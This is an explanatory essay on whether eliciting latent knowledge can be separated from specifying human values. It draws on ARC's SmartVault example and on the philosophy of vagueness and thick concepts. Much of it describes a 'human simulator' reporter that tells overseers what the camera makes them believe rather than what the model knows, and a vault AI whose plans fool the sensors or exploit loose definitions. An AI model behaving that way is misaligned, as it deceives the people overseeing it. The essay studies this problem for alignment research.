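# Can eliciting latent knowledge be separated from specifying human values?

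## The two problems and what it means to separate them

An AI system that learns to predict the world may pick up information that its users cannot check. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting such a system to answer questions according to that information. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people relying on them intend. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed the problem under this name in December 2021.

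Value specification is an older problem. It is to state what an AI system should aim at on behalf of humans, or to build a procedure that finds it. ELK seems to be about getting facts out of a machine, and much of its appeal is the hope that researchers can work on it without first settling what people value. Whether they can depends on what it means to separate the two problems.

### The SmartVault and its two reporters

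Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond and has a camera and many actuators (devices that move things). The owner can watch the camera but cannot work the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI works them. The AI's central part is the predictor, a model trained to take the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predict the video the camera would show if the SmartVault took those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

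This search selects for a good video, which could come from a safe diamond, a convincing fake on the pedestal, or a camera rigged to keep showing the pedestal as it was. More cameras help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system may find plans that get past any sensors people install, and partly because they think it is dangerous for an owner to be in a race against his own security system.

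They look instead to the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a rigged camera will show after the real diamond is stolen, something in its internal state almost certainly tracks the rigging. In that sense it "knows" about the theft, but the knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only video. So they add a component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. An honest "no" would let the owner reject a plan without understanding how the theft worked.

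The obvious way to train the reporter is on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. People answer questions about these cases, and training adjusts the reporter until it gives the same answers. The hope is that the reporter will stay honest in cases people cannot follow.

To show how the hope can fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows running from each variable to those that depend on it. Given the values of some variables, one can use the network to work out how probable the values of the others are. The predictor fixes the variables for the first part of the video and for the actions, infers the rest, and reads off the probabilities for the second part of the video. The human observer also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. One of them might be where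 the diamond is, with possible values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have one variable for every point in space (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that point. The human's variable is still a function of the predictor's variables, which finds the points where the diamond is and returns whichever of the human's places contains them. Writing this function down doesn't require an opinion about what diamonds are worth.

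Let *s* be the predictor's state once it has finished inferring, and *o* be what a human observer sees, which is the video and the list of actions. Let *f* be the function that turns *s* into values of the human's variables, and *H* be the inference that a human makes from *o*. The direct translator, the reporter that everyone wants, computes *f(s)* and gives the answer that a human ought to believe. The human simulator takes only *o* from the predictor, computes *H(o)*, and gives the answer that a human would believe after watching the video.

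In every training case people understood what had happened, so *f(s)* and *H(o)* agree, and both reporters get the same score. Suppose the vault's AI then finds a way of losing the diamond that leaves no trace on the video. The loss is in *s*, so *f(s)* places the diamond in the robber's pack, but *o* shows the diamond on its pedestal, so *H(o)* places it in the vault. Training gives no reason to expect the translator rather than the simulator. If the people who labelled the cases made any mistakes, training even favours the simulator, which copies them.

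Christiano and colleagues use the name *ontology identification* for the task of finding *f* when the predictor reasons in this tidy way. An ontology is the set of objects and categories in which a person or a model describes the world. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This mapping may be harder than it looks with the coordinates. People might think in terms of solid bodies and fluids while the AI works with atoms, or the AI might forecast the course of a society from regularities that don't involve any individual's beliefs. Christiano and his co-authors worry most about a mismatch too messy to describe as a difference in level. They also expect trouble from predictors that have learned to run optimisation processes of their own, and they say ontology identification could be 50% or 5% of the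 remaining difficulty.

In their full problem statement, a solution is a modified model that takes about as much computation to train and to run as the original, does the original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another. They have no formal definition of "knows". Until someone finds one, they rely on human judgement, and argue that this does little harm for now because the methods proposed so far fail in ways that nobody would dispute.

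### What value specification asks for, and what ARC leaves out

In the SmartVault example, the owner simply wants to keep his diamond. The example is designed so that all of the difficulty lies in knowing the facts. Most of what people would want from a powerful system is harder to state. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on alignment theory well before ARC existed, takes this as a starting point. It argues that because it is so hard to say concretely what "beneficial behavior" means, researchers need a way to build agents that reliably learn what to value.

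*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes the usual form of the learning task. A person's values are a function *V* that assigns a value to each outcome the person cares about. An outcome is a set of completely specified possible worlds, so "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is the set of all possible worlds in which the tower is there. The AI estimates *V* from the person's behaviour and tries to maximise its estimate, *V′*. This is difficult because many different value functions would account for the same behaviour.

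This is similar to the reporter's difficulty. People supply a finite set of labels for the reporter or of choices for inferring values, and in both cases more than one hypothesis fits all of them. The two problems differ in what would make a hypothesis right. Whether the diamond is in the robber's pack determines which reporter went wrong, even if no human ever finds out. It is much less clear what determines which of two value functions is really a person's own, especially if the person is inconsistent or has never thought about the case.

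Christiano and colleagues set these matters aside on purpose. They describe ELK as much narrower than alignment and list seven topics that it leaves out:

- the complexity or incoherence of human values
- the incentives of powerful optimisers
- what "agency" and "corrigibility" mean, corrigibility being roughly a system's readiness to let people correct it
- milder forms of optimisation, and Goodharting, which is what happens when a system pushes so hard on an imperfect measure of a goal that it loses the goal
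- the design of a philosophically competent reasoner
- counterfactuals and decision theory
- what "honesty" is, or what it takes to understand what a model is doing

Their reason is that, although they expect some of these problems to come up during work on ELK, they think it is much harder to solve a problem, or even to say what one wants from a solution, before a concrete situation calls for it. They also think the first steps on ELK look very different from the first steps on anything in the list. This is a bet on where to begin, so it is compatible with facts and values turning out to be tangled together later.

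### Four claims

The statement that ELK is separate from human values can mean any of the following:

- *The definition claim.* One can define the right answers to the reporter's questions without mentioning values.
- *The data claim.* Answers to clear factual questions are enough to train the reporter.
- *The order claim.* Researchers can work on ELK first and leave value specification for later.
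- *The sufficiency claim.* Determinate answers, meaning answers to questions that the facts settle, are all that a method of specifying values needs from ELK.

In the SmartVault example, the definition claim holds but the data claim fails. Whether the diamond is on the pedestal depends on where a certain piece of carbon is, not on anyone's values. Yet clear answers to clear questions do not pick out the right reporter, because the human simulator gives all the same answers.

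Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to fix the training with better data, and found that each could fail. They first imagined a human who operates the vault, thinks up ways to fool other humans, and then labels the results. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that uses everything humans understand to make the best inference it can from the video, because the operator's tricks all lie within human understanding. Next they gave the humans AI assistants to speed up science. But training a network may find things out more efficiently than even automated science does, and then the vault's AI can exploit physical facts that the assisted humans have not discovered. Finally they let the humans adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond, in which case the humans can no longer label anything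 except the video.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concludes that the data need help from a regulariser, a penalty during training that favours one reporter over another when both give the same answers. The regularisers it examines have counterexamples too. A penalty on complexity ought to favour the translator, which has to represent only how human concepts appear in the predictor's state, while the simulator has to represent a whole human model of the world. But if the predictor's network is big enough, the translation becomes more complex than the human model, and the penalty favours the simulator. A penalty on computing time also fails if the inferences a human would make during training take little computation to copy. Neither penalty involves a judgement about what is good, though. So even if data alone are not enough, whether human values have to be specified depends on what must be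 added to the data.

The data claim can hold even where the definition claim fails. Suppose the owner asks whether anyone was harmed during the night. Whoever writes the answer key has to decide whether a bad fright or a lost night's sleep counts as harm. Those decisions are partly about what matters in a life, so the right answer has no value-free definition. But a reporter trained only on clear cases, such as broken legs and quiet nights, might still judge unclear cases as people would. Children seem to learn the word "harm" in roughly this way, without anyone giving them a theory of it.

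The order claim can fail even if every question has a value-free answer. Suppose one reporter makes mistakes about the colours of visitors' coats, and another makes mistakes about whether the camera is pointing at a photograph. Both are wrong about plain facts, but nobody can say which reporter is good enough without a view of what matters. A team that had postponed every question about what matters would not know when its work was done. Christiano and colleagues face a mild version of this problem. To show that a method fails, they ask for a case in which the model hid something *that matters*, and they decide what matters informally, case by case. That is enough for diamonds and rigged cameras, so they can still start, but they rely on some judgment about values from the beginning. The order claim might also survive if the definition claim fails, since a team could start with questions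 about diamonds and take up questions about harm later.

Whether the sufficiency claim holds depends on the method of specifying values. One method scores whole futures by how good they are. Some of those futures may contain an alien form of life, and the method would need to know whether that life has moral worth. Christiano and colleagues give this example and say that the answer may require concepts that humans do not yet have. The method could therefore fail even if the other three claims were true and it had a perfect reporter, which correctly answers every question that the facts settle. Their own proposal instead asks the reporter about what happens to a person over the next day, for example whether she missed a meal, and leaves the larger questions to people who have had longer to think. This makes it a form of indirect normativity (specifying values through a procedure for finding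 them). They think there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation, their term for ELK limited to questions with unambiguous answers, is enough for the safe use of powerful AI.

Of the four claims, they hold the order claim most firmly. They would start with narrow elicitation even if they later needed something more ambitious, and they say that most readers should take this as the main reason for working on narrow elicitation. They hold the definition claim only for questions they chose because the answers are straightforward, and they consider the sufficiency claim a reasonable hope. They reject the data claim in its simple form.

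### The dependence in the other direction

The definition, data and order claims concern what ELK does or does not need from the study of values. The sufficiency claim concerns only whether determinate answers from ELK would be enough for a method of specifying values. It does not address whether such a method could work without any translation between models. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that value specification cannot begin without something very like the function *f*.

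He considers an idealised person who reasons perfectly with probabilities. She has a causal model of the world with many variables and a utility function over those variables, and she picks the action with the highest expected utility. Most of the variables are latent, meaning that she infers them and never observes them. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the light striking their eyes. They also care about how these things really are, rather than their own estimates of them. Someone who hopes that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily wants it to be true, not just to believe it.

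These two features cause trouble for any AI that learns values by asking. Wentworth imagines one that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one of the worlds, a genocide is going on in a distant country, but the pictures do not show it, or show it only occasionally in a news broadcast. She ranks that world low when she notices the genocide and level with the others when she does not, so the AI concludes that she objects to genocides that make the news. It has learned a function of what she sees in place of her values, which depend on what is there. The human simulator makes the same substitution when it answers questions. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, argues that even a perfect model of the human judge would not help, because a search for options the judge rates highly finds options that look good to people but may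 not be good.

Wentworth defines the pointers problem as working out which functions of which variables, in the world or in somebody else's model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. An AI needs an answer because planning with the person's own model gives bad predictions wherever that model is wrong, while the things she cares about may not appear in a better model. He regards the pointers problem as the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and the values themselves as the lesser part of the puzzle.

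Finding these correspondences is ontology identification, but eliciting latent knowledge and specifying values require different things of it. A reporter needs *f* to answer questions, and it can skip a question that has no answer. Value specification needs *f* to supply the inputs to a utility function, which still applies when an input is missing. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A reporter can answer that there are no ghosts, but a system meant to act on the person's behalf still has to do something about her wish.

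Taken alone, this supports the order claim, since it implies that value specification depends on translation being solved first. But in a comment, Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the name of the problem, accepted the diagnosis and objected to finding a general method of matching models and imposing it from outside. He argued that how to carry someone's concepts over into a new model itself depends on that person's preferences. Someone whose AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese would not want it to plan on that belief, however well it had learned her utility function. She would want it to reason from beliefs she would endorse on reflection, and to treat things like ghosts in the way she would endorse.

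If Demski is right about every concept, then *f* already contains some of what value specification was supposed to add later, and the definition claim is false. His argument is strongest for ghosts, where the new model allows several ways to extend the concept and no fact determines which is right. It is weak for the diamond, because once we know what is at every point in space, preferences have little left to decide about where the diamond is.

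A forum comment older than the ELK problem gives a sceptical view of how much the translation would achieve. It replied to a post that sketched an AI that learns human values from behaviour, with ontology identification as one part of the job. The commenter is almost certainly Paul Christiano, the first author of the ELK report, because the argument relies on his term, the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to infer what people want, given unlimited computing power and unlimited data about their behaviour. Even with these resources it is hard, because people make mistakes, and a system meant to do better than the people it learns from has to tell their mistakes from their aims. Christiano therefore urged researchers on goal inference to pay particular attention to how they model mistakes.

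The commenter argued that any solution to goal inference would probably also deal with ontology identification, but that a solution to ontology identification would not help with goal inference. The commenter also suspected that even the easy version of goal inference was ill-posed, and that a sensible approach to alignment would find a way around it. The original poster mostly agreed, but thought the translation was still worth working on because it would be useful for an AI that carries out concrete physical tasks without learning any values.

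This contradicts Wentworth less than it seems to, because solving ELK may be necessary for specifying values but not enough on its own. The two men disagree about which part is hard. Wentworth thinks it is the pointers, and the commenter thinks it is separating what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. On the second view, a complete solution to ELK would leave value specification about as hard as before, unless someone found a way to specify values without inferring them from behaviour. Even then, the commenter doubted that ELK would help much, because the ways he knew to avoid goal inference also avoided ontology identification by reducing everything to predictions of what humans would do or say. The plan that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2021 avoids goal inference but still requires solving ontology identification, and that combination makes sense only if the sufficiency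 claim is true.

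## Why a factual question can lack a settled answer

The sufficiency claim is about questions that the facts settle, and it is not always obvious which questions those are. The owner of the SmartVault may be unable to answer a question because he lacks evidence, he lacks a concept, a concept he has does not cover the case, or the question is partly about values. More information helps with missing evidence and, if it includes some teaching, with missing concepts. It cannot by itself extend a concept to a new case or decide what is good for someone, so in those cases ELK may require specifying human values.

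### Four questions about the vault

Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a glass copy and leaves no trace on the video. In the morning the owner asks whether the stone on the pedestal is a diamond. He understands the question and lacks only the evidence to answer it, which a jeweller could provide in a minute.

Suppose next that the thief got past the motion sensors by means of a physical effect that no human has discovered, and the owner asks why the sensors stayed silent. A true answer exists, and the predictor may rely on it, but the answer involves a concept the owner lacks. More sensor readings would not help him, because he would first need to learn physics that nobody can yet teach. Christiano and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which an AI knows that viruses cause flu and the people it works for blame miasma, or bad air.

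Suppose instead that no thief comes, but the vault's AI finds the diamond scratched and repairs it by replacing its carbon atoms, a few at a time, with atoms from another stone. By morning it has replaced 40% of them, and the owner asks whether this is the diamond he left there. He could know the history of every atom, and all of chemistry, and still be unable to answer. The concept "the same diamond" works well when a stone loses a few atoms or a thief replaces it outright, but nobody has ever needed it to work for cases in between.

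Finally, suppose the AI releases a mild drug into the guards' room to keep them awake, and the drug also makes them cheerful. The owner asks whether the night guard is happy. He can find out what her mood was each hour, how large the dose was, and that she would be furious if she knew. But whether this cheerfulness counts as happiness depends partly on what one thinks is good for a person.

A thought experiment separates the four cases. Suppose the owner gets unlimited evidence, but only in terms he already understands. If that answers his question, as it does with the glass copy, he lacked evidence. If it does not, he is taught every relevant concept, however long that takes. If he can then answer, as he can with the silent sensors, he lacked a concept. If the question is still open, two people who disagree about it state their positions without the disputed word ("same" or "happy"). Two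 people arguing about the diamond may discover that they agree on everything, including that 40% of the atoms came from elsewhere, that the stone never left the pedestal, and that it would fetch the same price. They were arguing about how to use a word, so the concept did not cover the case. Two people arguing about the guard will probably still disagree about whether her night went well and whether anyone may do this to her, which means their question was evaluative.

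The results will not always be this clear. If the diamond belonged to the owner's grandmother, he may care a great deal whether this is the stone she wore, and banning the word "same" will not remove that worry. His question is then hard to settle both because the concept of sameness does not decide the case and because one of his values depends on that concept. Other questions look open but are only ambiguous. The word "bank," for example, has two separate meanings, and the owner can say which one he means.

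### Whether a borderline question has a hidden answer

The repaired diamond is an example of vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, as "tall" and "bald" do. It introduces these cases under the heading "Inquiry Resistance" because further investigation does not settle them. Philosophers disagree about why, and which explanation is right affects whether there is a correct answer for a reporter to give.

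One answer is epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defended in a 1994 book. On this view, every vague word has a sharp boundary that people cannot discover. Replacing some exact number of atoms would turn the owner's diamond into a different one, so his question has a right answer, which a reporter could give or fail to give.

On this view, the definition claim would hold even for borderline questions. The sufficiency claim also seems to hold, because the facts settle every question. The data claim is harder to support. Clear cases lie well away from the boundary, so they are consistent with many possible boundaries, and a label for a borderline case would be a guess.

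Even apart from training, it is hard to see how the predictor could know where the boundary is, and ELK is about what the predictor knows. The video looks the same whether the owner's diamond became another stone at 35% or at 45%. According to Christiano and colleagues, one informal sign that a model knows a fact is that the fact affects how well the model does its task. An undiscoverable boundary has no such effect. So even if epistemicism is right that there is a fact about the boundary, the predictor may have no latent knowledge of it. It is also unclear whether the owner should want to know this fact. If an oracle put the boundary at 40.2%, it would be strange for him to be content at 40.1% and feel he had lost his diamond at 40.3%.

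Supervaluationism, in the version Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, holds that a vague word has many permissible precise meanings and no hidden boundary. A sentence is true if it is true on all of those meanings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose, for illustration, that the permissible meanings of "the same diamond" set the limit on replaced atoms anywhere from 10% to 70%. If the AI has replaced 2% of the atoms, the diamond is the same on every meaning, and if it has replaced 95%, the diamond is different on every meaning. At 40%, it is the same on some meanings and different on others, so "this is the same diamond" is neither true nor false. "Either it is the same diamond or it is not" is still true, because each precise meaning makes one half true.

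David Lewis called a similar picture semantic indecision. His example was the Australian outback. Many regions with slightly different borders could be the outback, and nobody has insisted on one. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, makes the same point about "bald", since neither the concept nor the way people use the word fixes an exact number of hairs.

If this is right, anyone who gives the owner a plain yes or no has chosen a meaning. The definition claim holds only if "the facts leave this open" counts as an answer, and only if people can tell which meanings are permissible without consulting their values. The data claim then requires that labellers can give that third answer. Otherwise their labels on borderline cases record choices of meaning, and the reporter learns to present such choices as facts. The order claim is affected least, because people can put off choosing a meaning until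 they need one. The sufficiency claim is doubtful wherever a method of specifying values does need that choice, for instance if the method must score a future in which the AI has rebuilt every diamond on Earth.

The same disagreement came up in the comments on *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum post about systems that would learn the mapping between ontologies by themselves. One worry was that without a true boundary between yes and no, there is no fact of the matter for a safety guarantee to cover. The reply was that the true function from situations to answers does not have to cover every situation. It can leave out the case where someone has taken a diamond apart molecule by molecule and put it back together, and the reporter can answer "ambiguous".

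That reply fits supervaluationism and seems right but incomplete, because the line between clear and ambiguous cases is no sharper than the line it replaces. If 40% is a borderline case and 2% is not, then for some percentages in between it is unclear whether the case is borderline. So a reporter that can answer "ambiguous" will sometimes face a question where it is unsettled whether that answer is right.

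### When choosing a meaning is a choice about values

A choice of meaning can be a mere convention. The owner and his insurer might agree that a stone is "on the pedestal" as long as its centre of mass is above the pedestal. They could have agreed on a different rule and been just as well off.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner started from a distinction drawn by Rudolf Carnap. Carnap separated questions inside a language framework, such as whether there are black swans, from questions about which framework to adopt, such as whether to use a language that refers to abstract entities. He regarded the choice of framework as practical. Rudner compared it to deciding whether the country should have a Democratic or a Republican administration, and concluded that it is a question of values. He added that W. V. Quine had shown that there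 is no sharp line between choosing a framework and accepting an ordinary hypothesis, and that all of science therefore involves values.

This argument is too broad to count against separating ELK from values. Convenience is a kind of value, but people who hope to postpone specifying values don't hope to do without a preference for short definitions. They want to postpone choices on which people's interests conflict or which change how somebody's life goes. A more useful question is whether the choice of rule would still matter if everyone knew the rule and could adjust to it. It would not matter for the diamond on the pedestal. But if an insurance policy pays out only when the owner loses "the diamond", the rule about replaced atoms decides who gets the money. Even then, the two parties could rewrite the policy to specify percentages, and the definition of "the diamond" would no longer affect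 the payout.

Adjusting in this way is harder when a powerful search procedure is acting on the word. Suppose the owner settles on a 50% limit because it is a round number, and the vault's AI then searches for plans that make money while keeping "the same diamond" on the pedestal. A plan that sells 49% of the atoms and replaces them with cheap carbon now counts as keeping the same diamond, so the owner has authorised a sale when he only meant to tidy up a definition. A stipulation that is harmless in conversation can therefore amount to a value judgment once it is part of an objective, and the person who makes it may not notice.

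### Safe, healthy and happy

The question about the night guard was evaluative even before anyone reached a borderline case. Philosophers call a concept like this thick, a label that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" do little more than evaluate, while thick ones such as "cruel", "tactful" and "courageous" also describe what they evaluate in some detail. Williams called thick concepts action-guiding, because someone to whom one applies often has a reason to act, and world-guided, because people who have learned one can apply it rightly or wrongly and can agree about new situations.

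The words people would most want to use in questions to a powerful AI look rather like this. Christiano and colleagues hope never to need correct answers in cases where it is ambiguous whether people are "alive, healthy, happy", because by then something has already gone wrong. "Alive" is mostly descriptive. "Safe" is less so, since it means that the risk is low enough, and how low is enough depends on what one would give up to reduce it further. For example, a locked door protects a guard from thieves but makes it harder for him to escape a fire. One could define "healthy" as functioning in a way that is statistically normal for one's age, which a biologist could apply without making value judgments, but a disease would then count as health if enough people had it. "Happy" can mean a mood, which the predictor may track quite well, or that someone's life is going well for her.

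Whether thick concepts are a problem for ELK depends on whether one can separate the description from the evaluation. Separabilists think one can, and that "cruel" means something like "knowingly causes great suffering", plus disapproval. If they are right, the reporter could handle the description and leave the disapproval to people, and the definition claim would hold for the part of the question that ELK has to answer.

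The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* discusses John McDowell's opposing "disentangling" argument. Suppose an outsider knows every descriptive feature of the acts that a community calls cruel but does not know why its members care about cruelty. McDowell doubted that the outsider could work out how they would apply the word to new acts. A surgeon can cause great pain without being cruel, while a parent who stops speaking to a child for a week may be cruel. Perhaps only someone who sees the point of condemning cruel acts can see what they have in common. Hilary Putnam also used "cruel" to argue that fact and value are entangled. Historians use the word to describe a ruler and parents use it to condemn a teacher, and Putnam did not think these uses could be separated into a factual component and an attitude.

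Williams agreed that the two parts cannot be separated, but he thought an outsider could learn to predict a community's use of a thick concept without sharing its values, provided the outsider imaginatively understood the concept's purpose. A good reporter would have to do something similar. It need not value the guard's happiness, but it must understand what people want to know when they ask about it. So even if the separabilists are wrong, the data claim might hold for "happy", as it might for "harm".

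In any single case, the reporter could also avoid the problem by giving the owner the facts about the guard's night and letting him apply the concept of happiness himself. He would hear about the drug, her mood and what she would say if she knew. This could settle the question because two nights that are alike in every factual respect cannot differ in whether she was happy. The method works as long as the list of facts is short, but the plans of a powerful AI may involve millions of facts, and someone has to pick out the handful that bear on how the guard is doing. If McDowell is right, no list of descriptive criteria can pick them out, because knowing which facts are relevant to happiness takes the same grasp of the concept's point as knowing who is happy.

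### Thresholds and probabilities

None of this affects the question about the glass copy, which everyone would call factual. But Rudner's main argument was that answering even questions like that one involves values. He wanted a better argument than the usual ones for thinking that science involves values, such as that scientists choose which problems to work on or that they have human failings. His opponents could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts and that a good scientist keeps her failings out of her work.

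Rudner's own argument is about what happens inside the laboratory, where scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People should demand a very high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can demand much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner thought it would be instructive to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had thought of the problem in those terms.

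Rudner argued that scientists would still make value judgments if they only reported how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide whether to accept it. In his view, determining that the probability is *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) reverses the argument, concluding that if accepting a hypothesis requires weighing the consequences of error, scientists should not accept hypotheses, because they cannot know what those consequences will be. For example, the statement that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the evidence might justify giving it to monkeys but not to children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the statement once and for all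 will therefore fail either the doctor or the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would not solve the problem, since that standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. She should instead give both the doctor and the vet the probability and let each decide.

Suppose the reporter puts the probability that the stone on the vault's pedestal is the real diamond at 90%. A guide has to decide whether to run today's tour, which earns her $500 if the diamond is real and costs her $500 in refunds and complaints if it is not. A dealer has to decide whether to buy the stone for $1,000,000. He can resell it for $1,050,000 if it is real and for nothing if it is glass. If *p* is the probability that the diamond is real, *G* is the gain if it is, and *L* is the loss if it is not, going ahead has a positive expected result when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

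| | Gain if real | Loss if fake | Expected result at 90% | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide | $500 | $500 | +$400 | 50% |
| Dealer | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | −$55,000 | about 95% |

If the guide and the dealer each ask whether they can treat the diamond as real, the right answer is yes for the guide and no for the dealer, although they agree about the evidence and neither is making a mistake. (Jeffrey pointed out that money is a poor measure of value when the stakes are large compared with a person's fortune, and allowing for this would make the dealer even more cautious.) A reporter that could only answer yes or no would need a probability cut-off. A 90% cut-off would mislead the dealer, and a 96% cut-off would lead the guide to cancel a tour worth an expected $400 to her.

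Jeffrey admitted that his account needed a theory of probability that nobody had yet supplied, that it would be hard to put into practice, and that it looked nothing like real science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. He answered Rudner's objection by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

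The objection is weaker against a reporter than against a scientist. The predictor in ARC's example already computes probabilities, and a reporter that translates them does not accept a hypothesis about them, just as a thermometer does not accept one about the temperature. But the people who rely on the reporter have to accept that its probabilities are trustworthy, and how much testing they should require first depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's argument therefore fully applies to them, which is another reason to doubt that a team could finish ELK before thinking about what matters.

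The form of the answers raises a further problem. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. If an adviser's audience wants one of five grades from "very unlikely" to "very likely", she has to round her degree of belief up or down, and which way she should round depends on which error would be worse. A reporter is in much the same position, since nobody can read the predictor's full probability distribution over everything in the vault.

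Still, a probability provides most of what one could want from an answer about an unknown fact. It changes as evidence comes in, and people with different stakes can use it to make different decisions. People can also check it, because about nine in ten of the claims that a good reporter rates 90% likely should turn out to be true.

Suppose the owner asks whether the repaired stone is the same diamond, and the reporter answers "60%". Every atom's history is already in the predictor's state, so no further evidence could change the number. The answer will never be established, so the owner can't check how often such numbers are right. He also can't use the number as the guide and the dealer used theirs, because their calculations depended on there being two ways the world might be, with either a diamond or a piece of glass on the pedestal. Here the two possibilities are only different descriptions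 of the same world. An epistemicist would say that the 60% expresses uncertainty about where the hidden boundary lies, but even then nobody could check it.

The number might still describe how people use words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* says that there is no absolute answer to whether a man of 180 cm is tall, and models the word by letting the threshold for "tall" vary around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 180 cm then exceeds the threshold with a probability of 50%, and a man of 185 cm with a probability of about 84%. Both men's heights are known, so the probabilities describe the threshold and, on one natural reading, how people use the word. Similarly, "60%" could be the reporter's estimate of how many people would call the stone the same diamond.

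The owner needs to know what the 60% measures, because the two meanings call for different responses. If there is a 60% chance that the stone is real, he should send for a jeweller. If 60% of people would call it the same diamond, a jeweller can't tell him anything new, and he has to work out what he wanted from the diamond.

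## The restriction to unambiguous questions

Christiano and colleagues want ELK to handle only one of the owner's four questions about the vault, whether the stone is a diamond or a glass copy. Narrow elicitation covers a question if the person asking already understands it and if anyone who knew the relevant facts would see that only one answer is right. The question about the glass copy meets both conditions. Narrow elicitation excludes the question about the silent sensors because explaining them takes a concept the owner lacks, and it excludes the questions about the repaired diamond and the cheerful guard because the facts alone might not settle them.

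The reporter may therefore never mention some important events, and ARC accepts this when the events are beyond human understanding and people have no way to ask about them. But people can still ask about a plain result even if they can't understand its cause. In the comments under ARC's announcement of the work, Ajeya Cotra gave the example of a robber who steals the diamond and hacks the camera with technology that nobody could explain to the owner. The owner can still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

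Ambitious elicitation would also cover what the narrow version leaves out, such as new concepts, border cases and questions about manipulation. Christiano and his co-authors doubt that the methods they have explored could extend to these. Even the narrow version is hard, because a question with a clear answer can be about something hidden from the person who asks it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) identifies such hidden variables as a reason why honest AI systems may be difficult to design.

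### A training rule that ignores unclear cases

A reporter trained to reproduce human answers exactly must also reproduce the partly arbitrary answers people give to unclear questions. One labeller may call a chipped diamond "damaged" while another calls it "fine". A human simulator can learn these habits but a direct translator can't, so training for exact imitation favours the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

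Christiano and colleagues suggest a more forgiving rule. To score an answer *A*, the training procedure comes up with an alternative answer *A′*, and the penalty is

*L*(*A*, *A′*) = 1 if *A* is unambiguously worse than *A′*, and 0 otherwise.

If people know in a training case that a thief left a glass copy, the reporter gets a penalty of 1 for answering "it is a diamond" when the alternative is "it is glass". For the stone with 40% new atoms, the reporter gets no penalty whether it answers "it is the same diamond" or "it is a different diamond".

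The rule has trouble with hedged answers. If the diamond stays in the vault after the reporter gave that a 10% chance, it isn't obvious that 10% was an unambiguously worse answer than 90%, because unlikely things do happen. The proposed remedy is to train the reporter on one specific description of events at a time. After the predictor is given the full video, it draws a description of what happened, and the reporter answers questions about the world in that description, where the diamond either stayed or didn't. To get a probability, one can draw many descriptions and count how often the diamond stayed.

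The rule also reduces errors in the training data. If the translator needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, the labellers' error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000, or the simulator gains by copying the errors. The labellers can achieve this by judging only the cases they are sure of. Christiano and his co-authors would add an AI critic that points out ways a human answer might be wrong, and the labeller would withhold judgement whenever the critic raised a serious doubt. Withholding judgement does no harm as long as enough confident judgements remain.

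The data claim still fails, because removing the unclear cases and the mistakes only takes away the simulator's advantage and leaves the two reporters tied.

The rule also means that training never penalizes an answer in an unclear case, so when the reporter is used, it may give any answer in such a case, including a confident "yes, everyone is fine".

### Why clear answers might be enough

Christiano and colleagues compare a good future to the diamond in the SmartVault. If AI systems can keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. They add that in a world that is going well, people can tell they are safe without settling borderline cases or using unfamiliar concepts. If it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI does not have to get the unclear cases right.

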